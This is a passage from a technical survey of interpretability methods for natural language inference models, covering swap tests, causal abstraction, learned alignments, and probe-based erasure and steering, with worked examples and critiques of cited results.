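Neither pair has the label "neutral" on its own. If the vector for "car" had carried the source's entailment label instead of *lexrel*, the answer would have stayed "entailment". But the swap would also give "neutral" if the vector carried only the word "car", since plants and cars are unrelated. A source with the same relation as the base can show whether the vector carries *lexrel* or only the word. For example, if the vector comes from "sitars" in a pair whose premise has "instruments", the algorithm predicts that the label stays "entailment", but a model comparing "plants" with "sitars" should answer "neutral".

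A swap test requires an algorithm that specifies what the label should be after the property changes. Intermediate variables such as *lexrel* meet this requirement by definition, but reasoning types mostly do not, because nothing specifies how the label should change if a pair required quantifier reasoning instead of negation. Researchers can therefore use swaps to test whether a model uses the components of a type, such as the presence of "not", but not whether it uses the type itself.

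### Seven million swaps

Testing every base with every source takes 2,678 × 2,678 swaps, about 7 million, at each location. This was too many to run at all 36, so Geiger and colleagues ran a random sample of swaps at each and chose the most promising location, the hypothesis's word at layer 3. They then ran all 7 million swaps there.

They did not expect the algorithm to match BERT on every swap, so they searched for subsets of MoNLI on which it did. They treated each example as a point and joined two points if the swaps in both directions gave the labels the algorithm predicted. A subset in which every point is joined to every other, called a clique, is a part of the data on which BERT and the algorithm agree on every swap. The clique must contain both values of *lexrel*, because otherwise no swap should change the label and a vector with no influence would pass the test.

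Finding the largest clique in a graph of this size is not feasible in general, so they used a greedy search, which repeatedly removes the point with the fewest suitable connections until only a clique remains. The search found cliques of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, the largest of which covers 3.7% of MoNLI. They calculate that if the swaps had produced random labels, the expected number of cliques with more than 20 examples would be below 10⁻⁸.

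One reading is that BERT uses *lexrel*, at least in part. Every swap of the vector at this location within the four subsets changed the decision as the algorithm predicts, and chance cannot explain that. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the model "at least partially embeds" a theory of lexical entailment and negation.

The other reading emphasises the gap between the two methods. Probes decoded *lexrel* at 34 locations across the dataset, while the swaps showed complete agreement at one location for 3.7% of the dataset. Anyone who had relied on the probes would have greatly overestimated the evidence that the model uses the relation.

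The gap is real, but 98 out of 2,678 exaggerates it, because a probe's accuracy is an average and a clique allows no failures at all. Suppose nine out of ten pairs of examples were joined, at random. The expected number of cliques of size k among n examples is

(n choose k) × 0.9^(k(k − 1)/2)

For n = 2,678, this falls below one at k = 85. So even with 90% agreement, the largest clique would probably have fewer than 98 examples, and a greedy search would usually miss it. The connections in MoNLI are certainly not random, so we can't infer the true rate of agreement from this, but it does mean that the size of the largest clique is a poor guide to how often the swaps failed elsewhere. Geiger and colleagues also note that BERT might match the algorithm on larger subsets, at other locations, at different locations for different inputs, or in individual units of a vector.

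A more serious doubt concerns what the vector holds. The 98 examples involve only 13 of the 69 words by which the paper groups MoNLI's pairs, which Geiger and colleagues take as a sign that the subset is coherent. But in a set of closely related words, a vector that stores only the hypothesis's word can pass for one that stores a relation. Take four invented pairs without "not":

| Premise's word | Hypothesis's word | *lexrel* | Label |
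|---|---|---|---|
| pug | dog | narrower | entailment |
| poodle | dog | narrower | entailment |
| dog | terrier | broader | neutral |
| dog | beagle | broader | neutral |

Moving "terrier" into the first pair makes the model compare "pug" with "terrier", which is neutral. Moving "dog" into the third pair makes it compare "dog" with "dog", which is an entailment. The algorithm correctly predicts the results of these and all the other swaps, twelve in total, even though no vector contains *lexrel*. This agreement fails when the sentences contain "not", because "not a dog" still entails "not a dog" but the algorithm predicts neutral. Swaps into negated pairs are therefore more informative.

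### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues said in 2020 that their method did not yet have a formal grounding. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) grounded it in the theory of causal models. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if researchers can match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network so that changing a variable always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part.

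Their simplest example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that it first computes x + y and then adds z. To test this, a researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3), replaces the supposed vector for x + y with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6), and checks whether the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

They also describe a network for which probing is completely misleading. Its three hidden units compute x + y, x + y + z and z, and the output depends only on the second. A linear probe recovers x + y perfectly from the first unit, but the network still outputs 6 when that unit's value is swapped.

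The main experiment used MQNLI, an artificial entailment dataset that combines quantifiers, negation and modifiers. In one pair, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". An algorithm solves the task by computing the relation between matching words, then between the phrases they form, and finally between the whole sentences. BERT scored 88.5% on the hardest version, and a BiLSTM scored 46.3%.

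For each phrase relation in the algorithm, the researchers ran a million swaps per location on 1,000 pairs that the model had labelled correctly, and again searched for cliques. They found sizeable cliques in BERT for almost all relations and much smaller ones in the BiLSTM. Linear probes on BERT decoded the relation between the two object phrases, such as "bread" and "stale bread", at nearly every location tested, and the results were much the same when measured by selectivity instead of accuracy. But only a few locations passed the swap test to any large extent, most clearly the one at layer 4 above the adjective in the premise's object phrase.

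BERT succeeded partly because its training data included the correct relation for every pair of matching phrases, not just for whole sentences. Without the phrase-level examples, its accuracy fell to 54.5%. The experiment therefore shows that BERT can use intermediate relations when it is explicitly trained on them, but it is weaker evidence that a model trained only on entailment labels would develop them. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) goes further by training BERT on the swaps themselves, to make it represent the phrase relations fully.

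### Learned alignments

Swapping a whole vector moves everything the vector holds. If *lexrel* occupies only part of it, the swap also carries over unrelated information, which may upset the model's answer. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, therefore introduced distributed alignment search, which learns the part to swap:

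h′ = hᵢ + P(hⱼ − hᵢ)

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the base and source vectors, and P keeps only the part of their difference that lies in a chosen set of directions. With the network frozen, training adjusts these directions so that as many swaps as possible have the effect the algorithm predicts. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that have the predicted effect. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to also learn how many directions to use, which makes it practical for large language models.

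The 2023 study also used MoNLI, but with another BERT, fine-tuned until it labelled every pair correctly. The algorithm now had two variables to swap, *lexrel* and the presence of "not". At layer 9 of the start marker, the method found 256 directions for each variable, and every swap had the predicted effect. Swaps had the predicted effect 67% of the time at layer 7 and 86% of the time at layer 11.

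The 100% accuracy is hard to compare with the earlier 3.7% because the two figures differ in almost every respect: the model, the location, the use of an average instead of a clique, and the training of the alignment. The paper's accuracies are also the best of three runs, measured on the data used to train the alignment. The paper compares them with a search over unrotated groups of units, which reached at most 64%. Its nine search results for MoNLI are identical to those it gives for an unrelated task about equal and unequal objects, so one set is probably a copying error.

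The same study also shows why perfect accuracy can mislead. Geiger and colleagues tested whether the 256 directions for *lexrel* held something simpler than the relation between two words. They trained a second alignment inside those directions for the identity of a single word, and 97% to 98% of its swaps worked. The directions held a "data structure" containing the two words themselves. Moving both words from one pair to another also moves their relation, so the original swaps would have worked either way. BERT uses this information to decide on a label, but at layer 9 it may not yet have computed which word is broader. In the equality task, by contrast, the corresponding accuracy was 51%, about chance, so the network had apparently computed "same or different" and no longer needed the objects themselves.

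### Can an alignment fit any algorithm?

A learned alignment, like a powerful probe, may solve the task itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that in the extreme case, where the alignment can be any reversible transformation, however complicated, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the task.

Two of the theorem's other assumptions explain why it holds. Different inputs must give different vectors in every layer, so a vector always identifies its input. Every possible output must also be reachable from every layer. Regardless of how the network itself solves the task, a sufficiently complicated alignment can then recover the inputs from the base and source vectors, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and produce a vector that makes the network give that answer.

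The experiments go beyond the theorem by including networks that cannot do the task. With a nonlinear alignment, small networks with random weights reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on the equality task, where guessing scores 50%. Language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on another task, which was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) compares the theorem to an old problem in philosophy, where loose definitions of computation imply that almost any physical system carries out almost any computation.

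The theorem is less of a problem in practice than it sounds, because it proves only that a perfect alignment exists, not that a researcher could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem also doesn't apply to linear alignments, which worked much worse on their random networks than on trained ones. But restricting the alignment to linear maps assumes that the network encodes its variables linearly, which linear probes already assume.

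Swapping part of a vector through a linear alignment can make a model appear to use information it ignores, and incidental encoding makes this problem worse. Suppose a vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for past tense and −1 for present, and the rest of the model ignores it. The model answers "entailment" if the second number is positive and "neutral" otherwise, so it answers "neutral" for both a base of (−1, −0.5) and a source of (1, −0.5). Swapping the whole vector changes only the tense, and the answer stays neutral. Swapping only the part along the diagonal direction, in which both numbers grow equally, gives a different result. The difference between the vectors is (2, 0), and its diagonal part is (1, 1). Adding that part to the base gives (0, 0.5), so the model now answers "entailment", as though it used tense to decide.

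*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a closely related illusion, in which a learned direction combines a part that has no effect on the output with a part that is normally inactive. The paper recommends removing the ineffective part and repeating the swap. If most of the effect remains, the direction is probably genuine. In the example above, removing the first number leaves no difference between the base and the source, so the effect disappears.

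In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found such connections in real language models, using linear alignments only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In one model, they made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the next verb was singular or plural. In another, an alignment seemed to locate the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition. But deleting the two directions it used lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them. Sutter and colleagues cite Ravichander and colleagues' work as evidence that models contain the unused directions this requires. A decodable but unused property can therefore cause learned interventions, as well as probes, to give misleading results.

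Comparing a learned swap with a swap of the whole vector exposes many of these cases. In the two-number example, swapping the part changed the answer but swapping the whole vector did not, because the rest of the difference, (1, −1), would have pushed the second number back down. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, for small changes in general, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder pushes the other way. On one benchmark, the paper found that the typical effect of distributed alignment search was two to three times that of swapping the entire vector. Training the alignment to match the effect of the real change in input, instead of rewarding ever larger effects, removed most of the excess.

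These objections don't apply to the 2020 experiment on MoNLI, which swapped whole vectors and learned no alignment. Swapping whole vectors can still create a combination the model would never produce itself, such as a vector for "car" in the middle of a sentence about holding flowers. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with this problem. The researchers in the 2020 experiment also had a different kind of freedom, because they chose the subset after seeing which swaps had worked.

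In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) show what can go wrong with such a choice and suggest a remedy. They trained a small language model to compute "(A and B) or C" and tested whether one of its vectors held the final answer. Swapping that vector had the predicted effect 78% of the time. They then searched for a subset of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs agreed. The subset consisted mainly of inputs for which "A and B" was false, so the final answer was the same as C. Within that subset, a vector that recorded only C would therefore have seemed to hold the full answer.

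To address this, they train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the subset. In this example the classifier succeeded, and the property separating the two groups, "A and B", was a variable missing from their hypothesis. For MoNLI, a classifier could similarly use the words and the presence of "not" to predict which new pairs belong with the 98, and the swaps could then be run on those pairs.

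## Erasing or steering along a probe's direction

Swap tests mostly do not work for reasoning types, but erasure needs only a probe. The researcher removes the probe's direction from the model's vectors, lets the remaining layers compute a label, and checks whether accuracy falls. Researchers can do this for any property with labelled examples, including whether a pair requires negation or world knowledge. But erasure tests a weaker prediction than a swap test does, namely that the answers should get worse if the model uses the property.

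### Removing one direction, then more

Suppose a probe answers "negation" when w · h is positive. To remove its direction w from a vector h, the researcher computes

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

This subtracts the part of h that lies along w, so w · h′ is zero for every pair and the probe can no longer tell them apart. For example, let w = (1, 2), and suppose that a pair requiring negation has the vector (4, 3) and another pair has (−3, −1). The probe's scores are 10 and −5. Since w · w = 5, the calculation subtracts 2w from the first vector and adds w to the second:

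- (4, 3) − (2, 4) = (2, −1)
- (−3, −1) + (1, 2) = (−2, 1)

Both now score 0. But a new probe with weights (2, −1) gives them scores of 5 and −5, so the property is still decodable.

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) therefore repeats the step, using a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier, removes its directions, trains another on what is left, and continues until no classifier can exceed the majority rate. In the example, a second round would turn both vectors into (0, 0), erasing the property and everything else.

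INLP hides a property only from linear classifiers. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of it to GloVe vectors of words associated with men or women. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still scored 85.0%.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which properties BERT needs to predict words. They erased each property from BERT's final vectors and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any erasure, its accuracy was 94% because the word was visible in the input.

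Any change to the vectors may lower accuracy, so they compared each erasure with removing the same number of random directions. In a second control, they restored the property by attaching its correct value to each vector and retraining the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the loss. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal |
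|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that the first four properties matter for word prediction and that phrase boundaries do not, at least at this layer. Probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of erasure, though six properties are too few to measure a correlation well.

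The size of the effect closely follows the number of directions removed. Erasing grammatical relations removed 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions, so it is not surprising that BERT stopped working. Erasing phrase boundaries may have removed too few dimensions to matter.

### Erasing with fewer directions

*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average vector. Equal averages are enough because, with a convex loss, replacing each vector with its class average cannot raise a linear classifier's average loss. If the averages are equal, the classifier then makes the same guess for every example.

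Erasure therefore only has to bring the averages together. The LEACE method does this with the smallest possible average change to the vectors:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors, and W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. P picks out the part that correlates with the property, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction for a property with two values, such as negation. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, LEACE removed 17 directions. INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still do better afterwards than always guessing the most common part of speech.

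The choice of method can reverse a conclusion. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments. BERT predicted 8.7% of words correctly after INLP erased grammatical relations, but only 4.7% after equally many random directions were removed. For the 45-class parts of speech, the figures were 14.6% and 4.9%. Random removal reduced accuracy more in both cases, so by Elazar and colleagues' standard there was no longer any evidence that BERT used either property.

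Results with LEACE again suggested that BERT's predictions depend on grammatical relations. Erasing these relations lowered accuracy to 86.8%, compared with 93.7% after random removal. This difference of about 7 points is much smaller than the 85 points INLP suggested. For the 45 parts of speech, the figures were 71.0% and 94.0%. Mean projection, a simpler method that removes the differences between class averages, gave similar results. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that a single mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

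Like INLP, LEACE can leave a property in place when a linear probe can't detect it. In the earlier table of negated and unnegated sentences about Laurie, the property was whether exactly one sentence in a pair is negated. The vectors of the "yes" pairs and those of the "no" pairs each average (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing. An entailment model whose classifier has a hidden layer could still use the property.

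### Damage to other information

A probe's direction often includes information that correlates with the property. In the earlier example of maximum-margin training, the first number in each vector recorded negation, the second recorded contradiction, and the probe for negation weighted both equally. Suppose a model answers "contradiction" whenever the second number is positive, regardless of the first. Erasing the direction (1, 1) from a pair at (3, 1) gives (1, −1), and the model's answer changes. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had used negation, because the erasure changed the second number along with the first.

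Kumar and colleagues proved that further rounds of INLP cannot undo this mixing. They also observed the damage in experiments on four datasets, including MultiNLI, where the property to remove was negation. The more strongly the property correlated with the label, the more task information INLP destroyed, until the classifier did no better than chance. When they started with a classifier that did not use the property, erasure made it either use the property or become less accurate.

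If most negation pairs are contradictions, LEACE can also remove information about contradiction when it erases negation, because the average vectors for "negation" and "no negation" differ in how they represent contradiction. Balancing pairs with and without negation within each entailment label before fitting the eraser should help, as it does for probes. Ravfogel and colleagues did something similar in their fairness experiments by training each round's classifier on examples from a single class of the main task.

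Erasure can also produce vectors that the model would never compute. In decomposable attention, the sums v₁ and v₂ cannot contain negative numbers, yet the projection above turned (4, 3) into (2, −1). The network H was never trained on such inputs, so its output may reveal nothing about how it handles ordinary ones. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls such divergences harmless if they lie in directions that later layers ignore, and pernicious if they activate pathways that are normally inactive. The two are hard to tell apart because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) observes, nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason.

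Some published effects of erasure are probably inflated in this way. *LEACE* reports erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models. The loss of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The loss of Pythia 12B rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting with word frequencies alone. A model that had lost only grammatical information could still use those frequencies, so part of the increase probably comes from vectors that later layers cannot process normally.

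### Erasing monotonicity and word relations

Nobody knows in advance which properties a model needs for word prediction. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested erasure on NLI-XY, where a model should need both monotonicity and the word relation to do well.

They used INLP on the final vector of the start marker, which the model's classification head takes as input. They erased the word relation, monotonicity, and a property combining the two. They also erased the entailment label as a check on the method.

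The erasure worked, as measured by probe accuracy. In RoBERTa with extra training on HELP, probe accuracy fell from 81% to 40% for the word relation, from 88% to 41% for monotonicity, from 64% to 21% for the combination, and from 78% to 41% for the label. The table shows how much each erasure changed the models' accuracy on NLI-XY, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy before | Word relation erased | Monotonicity erased | Both erased | Label erased |
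|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI and HELP | 80% | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −1.6 |
| RoBERTa, "double-finetuning" version | 80% | +0.1 | 0.0 | −1.7 | −16.5 |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 57% | +9.0 | −0.4 | −2.3 | +0.1 |
| BERT, SNLI and HELP | 46% | +0.3 | −2.4 | +13.7 | 0.0 |
| BERT, SNLI | 49–51% | +1.1 | −6.3 | +7.5 | 0.0 |

The first model still labelled 80% of pairs correctly after losing both variables, and 78% after losing the label. Rozanova and colleagues conclude that a model may use a property even if erasing it leaves the model's accuracy unchanged.

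The table supports this conclusion, but only the first two models could test the method, and the check clearly failed only in the first. Always answering "not entailed" scores 60% on the test set, so the last three models had little accuracy to lose, and their gains may only mean that erasure pushed them towards that answer. In the two BERT models, the label probe scored 47% and 42% before erasure, so there was hardly any label information to erase. In the second model, erasing the label did lower accuracy, to 64%.

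By the final layer, the model may already have combined monotonicity with the word relation and stored the resulting label, which could explain why erasing monotonicity had no effect. Monotonicity alone is a weak predictor of the label in this dataset, so erasing it at that point could leave the label in place. This explanation does not apply to the combined property, because that property determines the label.

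Rozanova and colleagues suggest that the erasure removed too little. A property with two or three values gives INLP few directions to remove, and the rest of RoBERTa's 1,024-dimensional space may hold redundant copies of the information. They discount nonlinear copies, arguing that the model's final layer is linear. But if no linear classifier could recover the label, a linear head could not have labelled 78% of pairs correctly either. Either the erasure was incomplete or the head decoded the label nonlinearly. The second is plausible, since RoBERTa's standard classification head has a hidden layer.

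### Keeping only the probe's directions

The same study introduces a reverse test, "mnestic" probing, which keeps the probe's directions and deletes everything else. In the two-dimensional example, it would turn (4, 3) into (2, 4), the part that erasure subtracts. The researchers added INLP's directions one step at a time and measured accuracy on NLI-XY after each step.

Accuracy rose sharply with the first few directions for the label and the combined property, and almost as sharply for the word relation. It rose much faster than with randomly chosen directions. For monotonicity, accuracy did not rise dramatically faster than with random directions, and Rozanova and colleagues consider the rise too weak to show that the classifier depends on monotonicity.

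They consider this reverse test more informative than erasure because it compares vectors with few remaining dimensions. But erasure tests whether the model needs the directions, whereas the reverse test measures whether they are enough for it to answer correctly. The word relation may also have an unfair advantage. Unrelated words always give "not entailed", so the relation's directions contain some information about the label, and monotonicity alone provides little. A vector reduced to a few directions is even further from the model's normal range than one with a few removed.

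The random controls gave erratic results. As few as three random directions could match the accuracy of the full vectors or do far worse. A single random baseline, as in Elazar and colleagues' study, could therefore make a property look irrelevant by chance, so Rozanova and colleagues recommend using several.

### Changing the sentences instead

A companion study, *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2023), changed the text instead of the vectors. It started from 400 NLI-XY pairs and replaced either the context or the two words. Some replacements should change the label. For example, "There's a cat on the pc" entails "There's a cat on the machine", but "There's a cat on the tree" does not entail "There's a cat on the fruit tree". Other replacements should leave the label unchanged. "There are no students yet" entails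 "There are no first-year students yet", and "There are no people yet" also entails "There are no women yet".

The measure is the share of replacements after which the model's answer changed, as the revised version of the paper (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2024, *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*) defines it explicitly. These are the percentages for replaced word pairs:

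| Model | Label should change | Label should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 35.0 | 34.1 |
| BERT, SNLI and HELP | 36.1 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 61.3 | 34.3 |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI and HELP | 75.4 | 27.6 |
| BART, MultiNLI | 61.8 | 34.2 |
| BART, MultiNLI and HELP | 76.6 | 26.8 |

BERT changed its answer almost as often when it should not have as when it should, which fits how poorly the word relation could be decoded from its vectors. When contexts were replaced, the paper's chart and ratings show that RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI was among the least sensitive models, responding to a reversal of monotonicity about as often as to an irrelevant change of wording. Training on HELP made RoBERTa and BART the most sensitive. A RoBERTa trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and two other datasets stayed insensitive, so more data alone does not explain the gain. But training on HELP also lowered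 RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiNLI, with neutral and contradiction merged into one label, from 94% to 67%.

These results agree with the probes on monotonicity, which HELP made easier to decode from RoBERTa. They disagree on the word relation, which HELP made harder to decode even though RoBERTa responded better to changes in the words. Rozanova and colleagues take this better response as new evidence that HELP improves how models treat word relations, but it could also come from better handling of monotonicity. In a downward context, replacing a broader-narrower pair with two unrelated words should change the answer from "entailed" to "not entailed". A model that treats every context as upward answers "not entailed" both times, so learning about monotonicity would raise its score even if it learned nothing about word relations.

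Changing the text avoids abnormal vectors, but it cannot show where in the model the information is. The measure also counts changed answers whether or not they are correct, so a model that was always wrong would get a perfect score.

### Steering to the opposite value

Steering moves a vector along the probe's direction instead of removing its component in that direction. The simplest version adds a multiple of w to h. Another version subtracts twice what erasure subtracts, which reflects the vector across the probe's boundary. In the example, (4, 3) becomes (0, −5), and the probe's score goes from 10 to −10. For monotonicity, steering gives a more specific prediction than erasure. If steering turns an upward context into a downward one and one of the words is broader than the other, the label should flip.

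*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) compared erasure and steering in BERT. The model had to complete sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door" with "locks" instead of "lock". An intervention on the grammatical number of "boy" should change it fully and leave the number of "keys" unchanged. Both effects were checked with separate probes, trained on data in which the two nouns' numbers were independent.

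Every method tested improved on one aim at the expense of the other, and none was reliable at all layers. All steering methods were more reliable than the erasure methods, and the more reliable interventions had larger effects on BERT's answers. The evidence covers only one model and two binary properties. It also cannot rule out changes that probes miss, because probes were used to check the results.

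### What each outcome supports

When erasing a property has no larger effect than removing random directions, the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses that property. The erasure may damage the representation more generally, as INLP did with grammatical relations in BERT, where LEACE, which changes the representation less, then revealed an effect. The test may also be too small to detect an effect, as in Sahoo and colleagues' steering experiment on Qwen3-14B.

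If accuracy does not change, the model probably does not need the linear form of the property at that position and layer. It may still use a nonlinear form or another copy of it, there or elsewhere. In October 2025, Huang and Chang's *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* showed how much location matters in a vision transformer trained to count objects. They moved vectors between images, as in a swap test, rather than erasing anything. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the model's summary token with over 90% accuracy, but moving that token's vector changed the answer only in the final layers. At the objects' positions, moving a middle-layer vector could change the answer from 1 to 2, although probes could not reliably read the count from it. In the final layers, probes scored above 90% on the vectors at these positions, but moving them had no effect.

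Huang and Chang checked the pattern on only 20 image pairs, but it suggests that erasure could fail to reveal a property that a model uses. If later layers are still writing the count into the summary token, erasing it from that token in the middle layers might have no effect.

The strongest result is an effect well above that of random directions. It supports the claim that later layers depend on something along the erased direction, though this may be only part of what the probe reads. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model they had told to answer factual questions incorrectly. Erasing the probe's direction flipped 18.1% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 0.7% for a random control.

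They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few of 16,384 learned features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly small changes to them affected the answer. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's score far more than removing those on both lists.

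The shared features were chosen partly for their influence on the answer, so they should have some advantage. But features chosen by influence score alone flipped only 5.4% of answers, so the overlap with the probe added information. The contrast was weaker on statements not used to choose the features, where the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The main experiments also cover only one layer of one model.
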